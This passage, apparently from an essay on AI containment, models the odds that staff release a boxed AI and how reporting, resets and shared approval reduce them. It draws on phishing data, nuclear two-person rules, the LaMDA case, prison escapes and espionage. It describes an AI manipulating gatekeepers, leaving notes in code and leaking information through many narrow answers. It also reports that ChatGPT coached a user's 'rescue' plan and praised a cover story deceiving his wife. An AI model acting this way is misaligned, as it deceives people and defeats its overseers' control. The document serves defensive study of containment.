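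| 0.001% in the first year, then doubles every year | 0.25% | 7.5% |

In the second row, the chances add up to 0.1% × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + …), which never exceeds 1 percent however long the AI keeps trying. Nine tenths of that risk falls in the first 22 attempts, while the gatekeeper is new to the job and still learning.

The arrangement in the last row is harder to manage. After a year without incident, it looks four times as safe as the one in the second row, but more than half of its five-year risk falls in the fifth year. An organisation that tested its staff only in their first year would be testing them when the risk was lowest.

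Even when an AI is certain to succeed eventually, the wait can be too long to matter. If its chance of success is 0.1 percent on the first day, half of that on the second, a third of the first day's chance on the third, and so on, the AI would need more than 10<sup>300</sup> days to have a 50 percent chance of having succeeded.

Wariness can also wear off. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, the gains from security training had disappeared after four or five months, and in one study after a single month. An AI could wait for a gatekeeper to forget the last attempt, but at one attempt every six months it would make only ten in five years. Even if p returns to 0.1 percent each time, the cumulative chance is 1 percent, the same as for daily attempts on somebody who learns. A gatekeeper who remembers an attempt for half a year is therefore well protected, provided they recognised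 it as an attempt.

### Short exchanges and resets

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed ways to control an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. Two of the precautions apply directly to repeated contact: keeping each exchange short and narrow, and resetting the system to its original state between questions.

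Jones and colleagues tested something close to the narrow exchange. Some students in their third experiment saw one line giving the AI's answer, with no argument and no chance to reply. The line changed 17 percent of answers to the final question, and a conversation changed 42 percent. When the AI had first built an honest record that students could confirm, the figures were 25 and 67 percent. The narrow format removed more than half of the effect, but a bare assertion from a trusted AI still persuaded a quarter of students to drop a correct answer they felt sure of.

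Shortening conversations without narrowing them seems to achieve much less. In the first experiment, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and the AI still won 79 percent of the final questions, which the students felt unsure about. In the second, longer conversations were associated with slightly less persuasion. A time limit for the human also doesn't restrict the AI's thinking time, which worried Vinge. That would require a limit on how much computing the AI may do before each answer.

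A reset erases what the AI has learned about the gatekeeper, including which approaches failed. The gatekeeper still remembers the earlier conversations, so only the gatekeeper can learn from a failed attempt. This should push p towards the falling pattern, especially if the reset AI makes a similar approach every time.

But nobody can reset the gatekeeper's trust. If an AI gives someone honest answers for a year, that person comes to believe it, and the next copy benefits without remembering any of it. Resets are also incomplete if the AI can read its own earlier work. An AI that writes most of a company's code could leave notes for itself in that code, and a user who begins with "as you told me yesterday" restores some of its memory. Wiping those traces as well would rule out most long projects, which are much of what companies want from AI.

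Restricting the AI's answers and resetting its memory work better together than apart. One answer limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries almost no information, but twenty a day for five years could carry nearly 40,000 bits, enough for a letter of about 800 words. To write that letter, the AI would have to remember how far it had got, and a complete reset after each answer would force it to start again every time.

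Organisations might also limit long contact by moving gatekeepers to other duties before they grow attached to the system. This can lower the risk if people mainly become easier to persuade over time, but can raise it if they mainly differ in how persuadable they are to begin with. In the example where 1 percent of people are persuadable, sharing 100 attempts among ten gatekeepers instead of one raises the chance of release from 1 percent to 6 percent, because the group is more likely to include a persuadable person. If everybody instead starts out alike and trust builds up, so that the chance of release is 0.01 percent on a person's first attempt, 0.02 percent on the second and so on, sharing 100 attempts among ten gatekeepers instead of one cuts the overall chance from about 40 percent to about 5 percent.

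## How reporting and shared approval change the odds

In most of the calculations so far, more people have meant more chances for the AI. But anyone it approaches could also report it, and an organisation with plenty of staff can require several of them to agree before the AI gets more access. Supporters of boxing can therefore argue that a large staff is less of a weakness than it seems.

### When one report ends the attempts

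An attempt can turn out in three ways. The gatekeeper gives way, with chance p. Or the gatekeeper reports the attempt and the report puts a stop to all the others, with chance r. Or neither happens, and the AI moves on to somebody else. The chance that k attempts in a row change nothing and the next one succeeds is (1 − p − r)<sup>k</sup> p. Adding this up for every k from zero upwards gives

p/(p + r)

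If each attempt has a chance p of ending in release and a chance r of ending in a report that stops further attempts, the cumulative chance of release can't exceed p/(p + r), however many people the AI approaches. Attempts that lead to neither only delay the outcome and don't change the chance that it is a release rather than a report.

If p is 0.1 percent and r is 5 percent, the limit is about 2 percent. The chance is 1.8 percent with only 50 people, so increasing the number to 5,000 adds almost nothing. Without reporting, the same increase would raise the chance from 4.9 to 99.3 percent. Reporting ends the attempts after about 20 conversations on average, so nearly all of the 5,000 people never talk to the AI.

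If managers act on only one report in ten, r falls to 0.5 percent and the limit rises to about 17 percent.

| p | No reporting, 5,000 people | r = 0.5%, any number of people | r = 5%, any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

Reporting also makes safety much easier to demonstrate. If r is reliably 5 percent, p only has to be below about 1 in 2,000 to keep the risk from 5,000 people below 1 percent. About 6,000 clean tests are enough to show this, compared with 1.5 million without reporting.

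### Employees as an alarm

The best evidence on how often staff report comes from phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* describes a 15-month experiment in which a company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated phishing emails, or 9.4 percent. In 4,885 cases, or 4.1 percent, they did what the email was designed to make them do, such as entering a password.

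Using these rates as r and p gives a limit of about 31 percent. That is roughly the chance that somebody would have fallen for an email before anyone reported one, if the emails had gone out one at a time and the first report had stopped them. Without reporting, somebody would almost certainly have fallen for one.

The university staff studied by Hydari and colleagues did worse. They reported 5.6 percent of the simulated emails and clicked on 12.5 percent, which gives a limit of 69 percent. When an email asked for login details, 3.0 percent of the staff gave them away. The limit for this more serious mistake is 35 percent.

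More recent click rates are lower. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives median rates of 1.4 percent for simulated emails and 2 percent for simulated calls and text messages, taken from the telecoms company Verizon's annual data breach report. According to the security company DomainTools, the base rate of reporting in the 2025 edition was 5 percent, rising to about 21 percent among people with more recent training. With the 5 percent reporting rate, the limits would be 22 percent for emails and 29 percent for calls and texts.

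For acts that seem routine, reporting lowers the chance that someone eventually gives way from near certainty to roughly one in three or one in five. That is still far too high when the act could release a dangerous AI. The 2 percent figure requires people to report about fifty times as often as they give way, which is plausible only for acts they know are forbidden.

The alarm also has to come quickly. In the 15-month experiment, about 10 percent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20 percent within 15 minutes and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. The researchers applied these figures to a phishing campaign aimed at 100 people in a company of 1,000, and expected 8 to 25 reports, with at least one in the first five minutes "with high probability". That is a little optimistic if there are only eight reports. If reports are independent, the chance that at least one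 arrives that quickly is 57 percent with eight reports and 93 percent with 25.

Employees didn't seem to tire of reporting, and the company's IT staff reviewed only about 1.5 reports a day. Office workers who used computers for varied tasks reported 22 percent of the simulated phishing emails they received, so engineers at an AI company might report more often than the average employee. But only 6 percent of the people who fell for an email and saw no training page afterwards reported it immediately. If an AI asked people to release it, most of the reports would probably come from those who refused.

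It's less clear how to get people to report more. Employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more of them, but the comparison group included people who had reported only harmless emails and may have been worse at spotting phishing to begin with. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested rewards on some of the 4,554 employees in a later study, which used three simulated emails over six weeks. Promising a reward did not significantly increase reporting. Emailing people a warning about the consequences after they failed a test made them less likely to click again, and worked at least as well as a page of training material. Reminders may therefore lower p with less effort than lessons, but the study doesn't show that they raise r.

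### When a report stops nothing

Employees can only report attempts they recognise. Phishing emails have familiar warning signs, but an AI that works with somebody all day may ask for a permission it appears to need for the job. A more persuasive AI would win over more people, and those it only half convinced would be less likely to report it. If better persuasion doubles p from 0.1 to 0.2 percent and halves r from 5 to 2.5 percent, the limit rises from 2 percent to 7.4 percent.

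Managers then have to believe the report. Of the 7,191 reports in the 15-month experiment that didn't concern the simulated emails, 82 percent were about harmless messages, spam or unwanted newsletters. The company could cope because software checked most of the links and attachments. No equally simple check exists for a complaint that the AI seemed to be angling for something, and shutting down a system that writes most of a company's code is expensive. Managers may decide to wait for more reports. If they act only on the tenth, the chance of a release before then is

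1 − [r/(p + r)]<sup>10</sup>

which is 18 percent for the same p of 0.1 percent and r of 5 percent. The chance is also 18 percent if they act on every report but restart the system nine times without fixing what made it try.

The AI may also make many attempts at once. If 100 more attempts happen between the first report and the shutdown, the chance of a release rises from 2 percent to 11 percent. With 1,000 more attempts, it rises to 64 percent. A persuasive conversation in the experiments took about 14 minutes, so an AI that talked with the whole staff at once could finish before most people had reported anything. An organisation can prevent this by limiting how many people the system talks with at the same time, though few companies would want to.

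The 2 percent limit holds for any number of people only if a report by one of them protects all the others. If 100 companies use the same system and none hears about the others' reports, each has its own 2 percent risk, and the chance of a release somewhere is about 86 percent.

The formula also uses the same p and r for everybody. When people differ, the chance of success can't exceed the highest p/(p + r) among the people the AI approaches, but that value may be high. In the earlier example, ten susceptible people each had a p of 10 percent. If their r is 5 percent and the AI approaches only them, its chance of success is about 54 percent. Avoiding known reporters would help it much less. In the university data, people who had reported one email reported the next 42.6 percent of the time, and everybody else still reported it 4.1 percent of the time.

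### Requiring several people to agree

Shared approval lowers the risk because every approver has to give way before the AI is released. If release needs the consent of three people who each have a 10 percent chance of giving way, and they decide independently, the chance that all three do is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, which is a hundredth of the chance with only one such person.

Now add a 5 percent chance that the AI has an argument that convinces everyone. The total becomes

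0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 percent

A fourth approver lowers this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and no number of approvers can bring it below 5 percent. The value of shared approval therefore depends heavily on whether such an argument exists.

Tuxedage doubted that there was any easy, universal way to control people, but thought there might be a difficult one for each person, which the AI player had to find. If so, a committee would be harder to persuade than one person, because the AI would need a different approach for every member. A LessWrong commenter, by contrast, expected that a superintelligence's best techniques would hardly depend on who was listening. Human players' experience supports Tuxedage's view, but it is weak evidence about an AI far more capable than they are.

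The rule also has to specify which people must agree. If three named approvers each have a p of 1 percent, the chance that all three give way is one in a million. If the rule accepts the consent of any three people out of 1,000, the chance that the AI gets enough approvals is 99.7 percent, because about ten of the 1,000 will give way and it needs only three.

| p | Any one of 1,000 people | Any three of 1,000 | Three named people |
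|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 99.7% | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 63% | 8% | 1 in a billion |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.015% | 1 in a trillion |

The one in a billion risk in the last column is too low to take literally, because it leaves out shared weaknesses, forged approvals and ways around the approval system, any of which is far more likely. But the comparison between columns is useful, because many companies let an engineer choose which colleague approves a change. If an AI helped the engineer choose, the risk would be close to the one in the middle column.

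Shared approval protects less over time if approvals don't expire. If the AI tries 100 times to persuade each of three named approvers, with a 1 percent chance of success each time, and anyone who gives way stays convinced, the chance of getting all three is 25 percent. If consent lapses unless all three give it on the same occasion, the chance over 100 occasions is only 0.01 percent. Giving every approval a short expiry date is therefore an easy way to protect against an AI that can keep trying.

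### The two-person rule

The best-known form of shared approval protects nuclear weapons. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the US Air Force aims to stop anyone acting alone from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. In missile silos, the crew must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both in time. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* applies the same idea to other crucial assets, a category that could easily include the stored parameters of a dangerous AI.

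Under the Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996), almost every operation with a weapon required at least two authorised people, who had to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task. An engineer who approves a change to an AI's permissions without understanding it wouldn't meet that standard. The same rules kept the number of people involved to the minimum the work allowed, so the department evidently still worried about N even with shared approval.

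A later directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), excludes people from the two-person teams if they have access to a category of secrets about how someone could deliberately set off a weapon without authority. Presumably such a person might be able to defeat the safeguards without their partner noticing. The equivalent for AI would be to bar the people who know most about the weaknesses of the permission and monitoring systems from approving requests. That would be awkward, since they may also be best able to judge a request.

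The directive also makes the President the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. The two-person rule guards against a rogue crew member, but not against a bad decision by the President. Companies may have a similar gap. If the chief executive can order a release alone and has a p of 1 percent, the risk is at least 1 percent, even if the three lower-level approvers are as reliable as the table suggests.

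### When extra approvers take less care

People may also be less careful when they know someone else will check. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who had to independently confirm the identity of some helicopters. The second pilot couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each assumed the other had identified them correctly.

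Carroll was responding to Sagan (2004), who argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Sagan warned of this kind of shirking, but also that extra guards can all fail for the same reason and that an organisation may take more risks because it feels safer. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of these three concerns.

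Much depends on how quickly people's care declines, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that no public data show this. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn tried a version in which each additional guard instead multiplies everybody's effectiveness by 0.85. The same two assumptions can be applied to approvers, any one of whom can stop a bad request by noticing what is wrong with it:

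| Approvers | Chance of stopping a bad request if care stays the same | If each extra approver takes off 15 points | If each extra approver multiplies care by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91% |

Bunn found the last column's assumption more plausible because people experienced in protecting nuclear sites use many guards, which they probably wouldn't do if six of them were useless. Under either assumption, a second approver is a clear improvement, and having more than three adds little.

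Bunn also argued that a larger staff can be safer. Adding people raises the chance that one of them is a traitor, as Sagan said, but a very small team may not have enough people to put two on every critical task. Russia's nuclear guards use a three-man rule, which requires even more people. One traitor would also do less harm among 20 guards than among five. An AI company with a larger staff can choose approvers who don't use the system in their own work and have nothing to gain from widening its access.

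That advantage disappears if the company grows too quickly to choose people carefully. Bunn cites evidence that after the September 2001 attacks, when regulators demanded more security, some American nuclear plants overworked their guards, trained new ones for less time and checked their backgrounds less thoroughly. AI companies that have multiplied their staff within two years may be tempted to do the same.

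### Whether approvers should talk to each other

When a rule requires every approver to agree, one refusal is enough to block a request, so an approver who notices a problem doesn't need to convince the others. Discussing the request seems a natural way to warn them, but it also gives them a chance to change that approver's mind.

If the AI has an independent 10 percent chance of convincing each of three approvers, it has a 0.1 percent chance of convincing all three and a 2.7 percent chance of convincing exactly two. If those two then persuade the third half the time, without the AI's involvement, the total chance of release rises to about 1.5 percent, roughly fifteen times what it would be if the approvers had never spoken.

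Discussion can help when each approver has only part of the evidence. One may know that the AI asked for the same access last month, and another that its stated deadline is false. Neither fact alone may seem enough to justify a refusal, but the two together may. A sensible compromise would be for approvers to record their decisions separately before they talk, and then be allowed to change approvals to refusals but not the reverse.

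Such a rule also causes more mistaken refusals. If each approver independently rejects 10 percent of reasonable requests, three approvers will together block about 27 percent of them. Staff who are delayed this often will look for ways around the rule, or approvers will start to agree automatically. Shared approval is therefore more likely to last if an organisation reserves it for a few acts, such as copying the model's parameters or switching off its monitoring.

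A majority rule causes fewer mistaken refusals but makes release easier. With the same p of 10 percent, at least two of three independent approvers give way 2.8 percent of the time. Discussion could correct errors or spread them under this rule, because a lone objector can block release only by persuading another approver. The experiments on AI persuasion don't show which effect would be stronger, since each participant talked with the AI alone.

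### Gatekeepers the AI never meets

Yudkowsky listed committees among his variants of the game in 2002, and LessWrong users have since proposed more elaborate arrangements. One commenter suggested several gatekeepers, some hidden from the AI, who would all have to agree to release it. One gatekeeper would only read transcripts, and neither the AI nor the gatekeeper talking to it would know who this reader was. The plan also included scheduled breaks and a delay before any release. Other readers would each either examine a single line of argument and block release until they were satisfied, or look for lies and destroy the AI if they found any.

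The plan is meant to counter the methods of successful AI players, who tailor their arguments to one person and keep up the pressure. An AI can't easily study readers it doesn't know exist. The readers can also raise the alarm when the gatekeeper doesn't recognise an attempt. If they caught half of all attempts, r would be 50 percent, and the limit for a p of 0.1 percent would fall to 0.2 percent. But they would have to read every conversation, which is feasible for one gatekeeper but not for 5,000 people who use the system all day.

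Another commenter answered that a capable AI could keep up the pressure despite the breaks. The commenter also doubted the plan to have separate copies of the AI talk with different gatekeepers without shared memory, since each copy could work out what the others would say. A third commenter replied that the AI would find this much harder than the ordinary game, because it would have to prepare for every arrangement its keepers might have chosen. This seems right about current systems, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can predict its keepers well.

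Some critics rejected the whole exercise. One compared it to keeping a bear in the house to eat the food waste and then debating how to chain it up. Another feared that people who knew about the precautions would put less effort into proving that the AI was safe. Sagan similarly worried that organisations that feel safer take more risks. A defender of the precautions pointed out that people can drive carefully and still wear a seatbelt. Both points are reasonable, but the critics' advice not to build a dangerous AI doesn't help an organisation that already has one.

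In another LessWrong discussion, somebody argued that extra gatekeepers would only add half an inch to a five-inch fence, since a mind that can manipulate one human brain can manipulate several. The commenter who had proposed them thought this estimate was wrong by orders of magnitude. In terms of the earlier calculation, they disagree about the chance of an argument that convinces everyone. Extra gatekeepers add little if that chance is close to 100 percent, but having three approvers helps a lot if it is 5 percent.

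Another objection in the same discussion was that the AI could start with the weakest member and use that person to persuade or pressure the others, who might find it easier to resist a machine than a colleague. The suggested remedy was to remove anyone who showed signs of being persuaded. This would help if the signs were visible, but it would also give a partly convinced gatekeeper a reason to hide them.

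*The AI Box Box* proposes that the person who talks with the AI should have no power to release anything. That person makes a brief statement to a committee that has never met the AI, and the committee must agree unanimously before any of the statement's contents go further. The AI would have to persuade people it can't observe, through a messenger and without a dialogue. The plan also calls for drugs to stop everyone involved from remembering what the AI said. This is neither practical nor wise, and the essay acknowledges that alcohol, the obvious candidate, would make people easier to manipulate.

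Companies could do something close to this without the drugs. They could take the power to widen access away from everyone who works with the AI and give it to a few people who don't. The essay warns that its method is slow and that competition could lead people to weaken it. If those few people relied on the AI to summarise the requests, it would also have a way to influence their decisions again.

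### Using both safeguards together

Reporting makes shared approval much stronger, because the AI then needs several successes before the first report. If three people must agree and any report ends the attempts and cancels the consent already given, the chance of release is at most

[p/(p + r)]<sup>3</sup>

With a p of 1 percent and an r of 5 percent, the limit is about 0.5 percent. It holds even when any three of 1,000 people can give approval. Without reporting, that rule gave the AI a 99.7 percent chance of success. An organisation that can't restrict approval to a few named people can therefore get much of the same protection from staff who report attempts. But if managers ignore nine out of ten reports, the limit rises to 30 percent.

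Both safeguards fail when the AI thoroughly convinces the people involved, because they will consent to its release and see nothing to report. If there is a 5 percent chance that the AI has an argument that works on everyone, the risk of release remains about 5 percent even with both safeguards, unless some of the people who must agree never hear the argument.

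## Cases in which one person among many gave way

There is no known case of a person releasing a dangerous AI from containment, so anyone checking the estimate has to use similar cases. In some, a chatbot won people over during ordinary use. In others, people helped prisoners escape or gave secrets to a foreign government, and the prisoners and governments certainly wanted something from them.

### An engineer at Google

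In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began talking with LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, to check it for discriminatory language. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reports that the conversations moved on to religion and the system's rights. LaMDA's replies changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. By April 2022 he was using a shared document to ask top executives whether LaMDA was sentient. Two senior managers looked into his claims and rejected them. He invited a lawyer to represent the system and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on leave in early June for breaking its confidentiality policy and dismissed him in July, as CNN (2022) reported.

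Lemoine broke his employer's rules on LaMDA's behalf and lost his job, which is more than any participant in the persuasion experiments did, though nothing in these accounts suggests that he gave it any forbidden access. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction.

Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who had reacted as Lemoine did. If "hundreds" means 500, one person in 500 gave way over about eight months. One case among 500 people is consistent with a true chance between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. The count may also be too low, because Lemoine had a collaborator when he presented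 his evidence, and anyone who agreed with him had good reason to keep silent after seeing what happened to him.

Ordinary screening would probably not have excluded Lemoine. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's ethics research, used to introduce him to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". An organisation looking for a principled gatekeeper might have chosen him, and his principles led him to take LaMDA's side. He was also an ordained priest, and he told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person.

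Lemoine seems to have done much of the persuading himself. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said it was an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person. The conversation became more fluent once she followed his advice on how to talk to it. Mitchell read a shortened version of his document and saw only a computer program.

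Lemoine told his managers his views, so nobody had to detect them, yet he kept his access for about two more months. Just before losing it, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take care of it. No one replied. If silence means that none of the 200 was convinced, the chance that such a message convinces a reader is probably below 1.5 percent. This somewhat reduces the concern that one convert will recruit others, at least by mass email.

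### Users who tried to free a chatbot

James, a technology worker in upstate New York, tried to rescue ChatGPT, which he believed was conscious. Gold, in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, reports that he began discussing the nature of AI with the chatbot in May 2025 and by June was trying to "free the digital God from its prison". He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement, where he planned to house it. ChatGPT told him what to buy and coached him through the commands. When he told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, ChatGPT praised the cover story and wrote that "it buys us time".

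James was a user, the third group in the earlier division. He couldn't have moved the system anywhere from home, because OpenAI keeps the model's parameters on its own servers. An engineer with permission to copy the parameters could have done far more with the same belief, but might also have been harder to convince. James was persuaded partly because ChatGPT remembered old conversations without his help. OpenAI's staff would have known that the company had extended ChatGPT's memory, but he didn't.

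His wife might have raised the alarm, but he had misled her, with ChatGPT's encouragement. The episode lasted nine weeks and ended when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who had had a similar experience. Over three weeks, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the two of them had invented a new kind of mathematics and discovered a huge security flaw. Brooks also came to believe that this mathematics had made the chatbot sentient and let it operate outside its rules (Michigan Public, 2026).

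Brooks had doubts and repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check, but it assured him each time that the discovery was real. He began to see that the story was false only when he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. In each case, a source outside the conversation freed the man from his belief. This supports letting gatekeepers consult somebody else, which the AI-box game forbids.

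Brooks also wrote to security agencies and academics, many of them suggested by ChatGPT, but nobody responded. Messages like these become dangerous only if the recipient acts on them. So far, recipients in these cases have mostly ignored them, although a capable AI could write more convincing ones.

Nobody has shown that LaMDA or ChatGPT was trying to escape, even though ChatGPT helped James with his plan. James now thinks that an earlier conversation about conscious AI had prompted it to role-play. The MIT professor Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Gold that developers train these systems to give responses that people judge to be good, which may lead a chatbot to go along with a story its user enjoys. A system that was planning to escape would also have little reason to spend nine weeks on someone who couldn't release it. The cases are therefore evidence of how susceptible people are, but not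 of how they would fare against a planned attempt.

### A tiny share of a billion users

Press reports describe only a few people like James and Brooks, but many more users are in a vulnerable state. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common such states are among its users. According to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), about 0.07 percent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent show signs of relying on the chatbot emotionally in place of people.

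City AM's *ChatGPT: OpenAI’s safety upgrade offers an illusion of care* puts the first figure at roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. The second figure would then be 1.2 million people. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, so the same shares would now be 840,000 and 1.8 million people. The shares may have changed, since OpenAI has replaced its models several times.

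In any population of this size, many people are psychotic or manic in a given week whatever software they use, so these figures do not count people whom a chatbot has harmed. They also do not directly measure how many would try to free an AI.

If a company's 5,000 employees resembled ChatGPT's users, three or four would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and seven or eight would show signs of emotional reliance. In a group of 50 such employees with authority to release the system, the chance that at least one would show these signs that week would be about 3 percent for psychosis or mania and 7 percent for emotional reliance.

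If one user in a million were as determined as James was, there would be 1,200 such users, enough for years of news stories. If staff were no different from users, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 employees was that determined would be 0.5 percent. News stories about users who want to free a chatbot could therefore appear steadily even if the risk that an employee will free one is low.

Users with no access can still pressure the people who have it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt attached to the model and others because they preferred it for their work. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026 despite another campaign.

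A campaign has no fixed membership, so we can't use it to calculate a rate per person. This also wasn't a release from containment, because the company decided openly and GPT-4o gained no new kind of access. But the first campaign changed a decision by people with authority, and the model didn't have to persuade any of them. An AI that many people loved would have allies when its developer wanted to shut it down, which is what is supposed to happen after someone reports that it tried to get out.

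### Two helpers at Clinton Correctional Facility

Prisoners resemble the AI in the argument more closely than a chatbot like LaMDA does, since many of them want to get out and can spend years talking with their guards. The commenter who compared the AI-box game to conversations between prisoners and guards was right that the prisoners nearly always lose. One exception came on 6 June 2015, when two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State with about 3,000 inmates, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Prison Break*.

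Two employees helped the prisoners who escaped from Clinton Correctional. Joyce Mitchell, a supervisor in the prison's tailor shop, smuggled in some of the tools, according to WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016). The television station WTSP reported that Gene Palmer slipped the men supplies in meat and received a six-month sentence. If about 1,000 employees had contact with prisoners, a round number chosen only for illustration, 1 in 500 helped.

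Neither helper could have opened the prison gate, but the prisoners escaped with the tools because other people's precautions also failed. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, investigated for a year and called the lapses "longstanding", as quoted in Prison Legal News' *New York prison scrutinized employees charged following high profile escape*. Officers at the front gate had not searched employees' bags as the rules required. Officers had also searched cells inadequately and carried out the night counts of prisoners negligently or not at all.

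Sweat spent 85 nights outside his cell, working in the tunnels under the prison, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general's report blasts security lapses*. If each night's count had independently had even a 5 percent chance of finding him missing, his chance of going unnoticed for all 85 nights would have been only about 1 percent. Either the counts must have had almost no chance of catching him, or they all failed for the same reason. The Inspector General's findings point to a shared reason, because staff who stop taking one check seriously have often stopped taking the others seriously too.

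This is a problem for an organisation that relies on several technical barriers and expects them to fail independently. On paper, Clinton had bag searches, cell searches, night counts and supervisors. An AI company might have access reviews, activity logs, alarms and a security team, all run by people who have never seen a real attempt.

Staff did not notice the holes in the cell walls in the days before the escape, and nobody raised the alarm in time. Searchers killed Matt after three weeks and then shot and recaptured Sweat. The state suspended a dozen employees, including the superintendent. In *O'Donnell Statement Regarding the Inspector General Report on Clinton Escape*, state legislator O'Donnell put the cost of the manhunt at $23 million. An escaped AI could be even harder to find, since a copied program can run in many places at once.

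### Spies among people with security clearances

Governments have had the same problem as AI companies for much longer. They give secrets to millions of screened people, and a hostile intelligence service needs the help of only a few. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept a database of American spies since 1987. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) draws on its files on 173 people from 1947 to 2007, or slightly fewer than three a year.

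Calculating a yearly rate per person also requires the number of people with security clearances, which was more than four million in the mid-2010s and changed a good deal over the decades. If the average was roughly three million, about one cleared person in a million became a known spy each year. An average of two million would make the rate 1 in 700,000, and an average of five million would make it 1 in 1.8 million. The database covers American citizens in general, not only those with clearances, so some of the 173 may never have held one, which would make the true rate for known cases a little lower.

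Undetected spies could raise the estimated rate much more. John Walker, whose case led to the creation of PERSEREC, betrayed the navy's secrets for 20 years before he was arrested in 1985, according to Herbig (2017) in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. His former wife had reported him. If one spy in ten is ever caught, the true rate is about 1 in 100,000 a year.

At a rate of one in a million, a company with 5,000 employees has a 0.5 percent chance of at least one betrayal in a year. At one in 100,000, the chance is 5 percent in a year and 22 percent over five years. The company's rate may be higher, because few companies investigate their staff as thoroughly as governments investigate people who handle secrets. It may also be lower, because a contained AI would usually find it harder to pay people than a foreign government would.

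The rate of one in a million combines the chance of being approached with the chance of giving way, and foreign services never approach most people with clearances, so the rate shouldn't be read as a value of p. If they approached everybody once a year, p would be about one in a million. If they approached one person in 100, p would be about 1 in 10,000, and if they approached one in 10,000, it would be about 1 in 100. The known cases are therefore consistent with the whole range that seemed defensible for trained employees. An AI that works with everybody all day could approach far more people than any foreign service does, so a low rate of espionage doesn't imply a low rate of release.

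Some spies volunteered without being approached. Walker offered his services to the Soviet Union and went on to run a ring. A ring also breaks the assumption that people decide independently, because several of the 173 names may trace back to one person who decided to spy and then involved friends and relatives.

### Why famous cases are poor samples

Turning the three cases into yearly rates produces wildly different answers:

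| Case | People exposed | Period | Known to have given way | Rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff and LaMDA | "Hundreds", taken as 500 | About 8 months | 1 | 1 in 330 |
| Clinton prison staff | Taken as 1,000 | 1 year | 2 | 1 in 500 |
| Americans with clearances | Taken as 3 million | 61 years | 173 | 1 in a million |

The first two rates are high largely because of how the cases were selected. The Google and Clinton prison cases are well known because somebody gave way. Suppose 100 organisations each have 500 people working with a chatbot, and one of those 50,000 people does what Lemoine did. Journalists will write about that person's employer, and a reader who divides one by that employer's 500 people will get a rate 100 times too high.

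The choice of period affects the rate in the same way. Counting only the year of the escape gives 1 in 500 for Clinton. If no staff member had helped a prisoner escape in the previous nine years, counting all ten years would give 1 in 5,000. The espionage rate is less affected because PERSEREC counts cases across the whole country for six decades, including years with very few cases.

The LaMDA rate seems too high to be typical. At that rate, about 15 employees in a company of 5,000 would publicly take an AI's side every year, as Lemoine did, and that many cases would be hard to miss.

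Secrecy, by contrast, makes known cases understate how often people give way. All these cases came to light because the helper spoke out, the prisoners disappeared or somebody caught the spy. An employee who gives an AI a little extra access and tells nobody would not appear on any list. Small acts are more likely to stay hidden than large ones, so known cases probably understate partial release the most.

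### People who need little persuading

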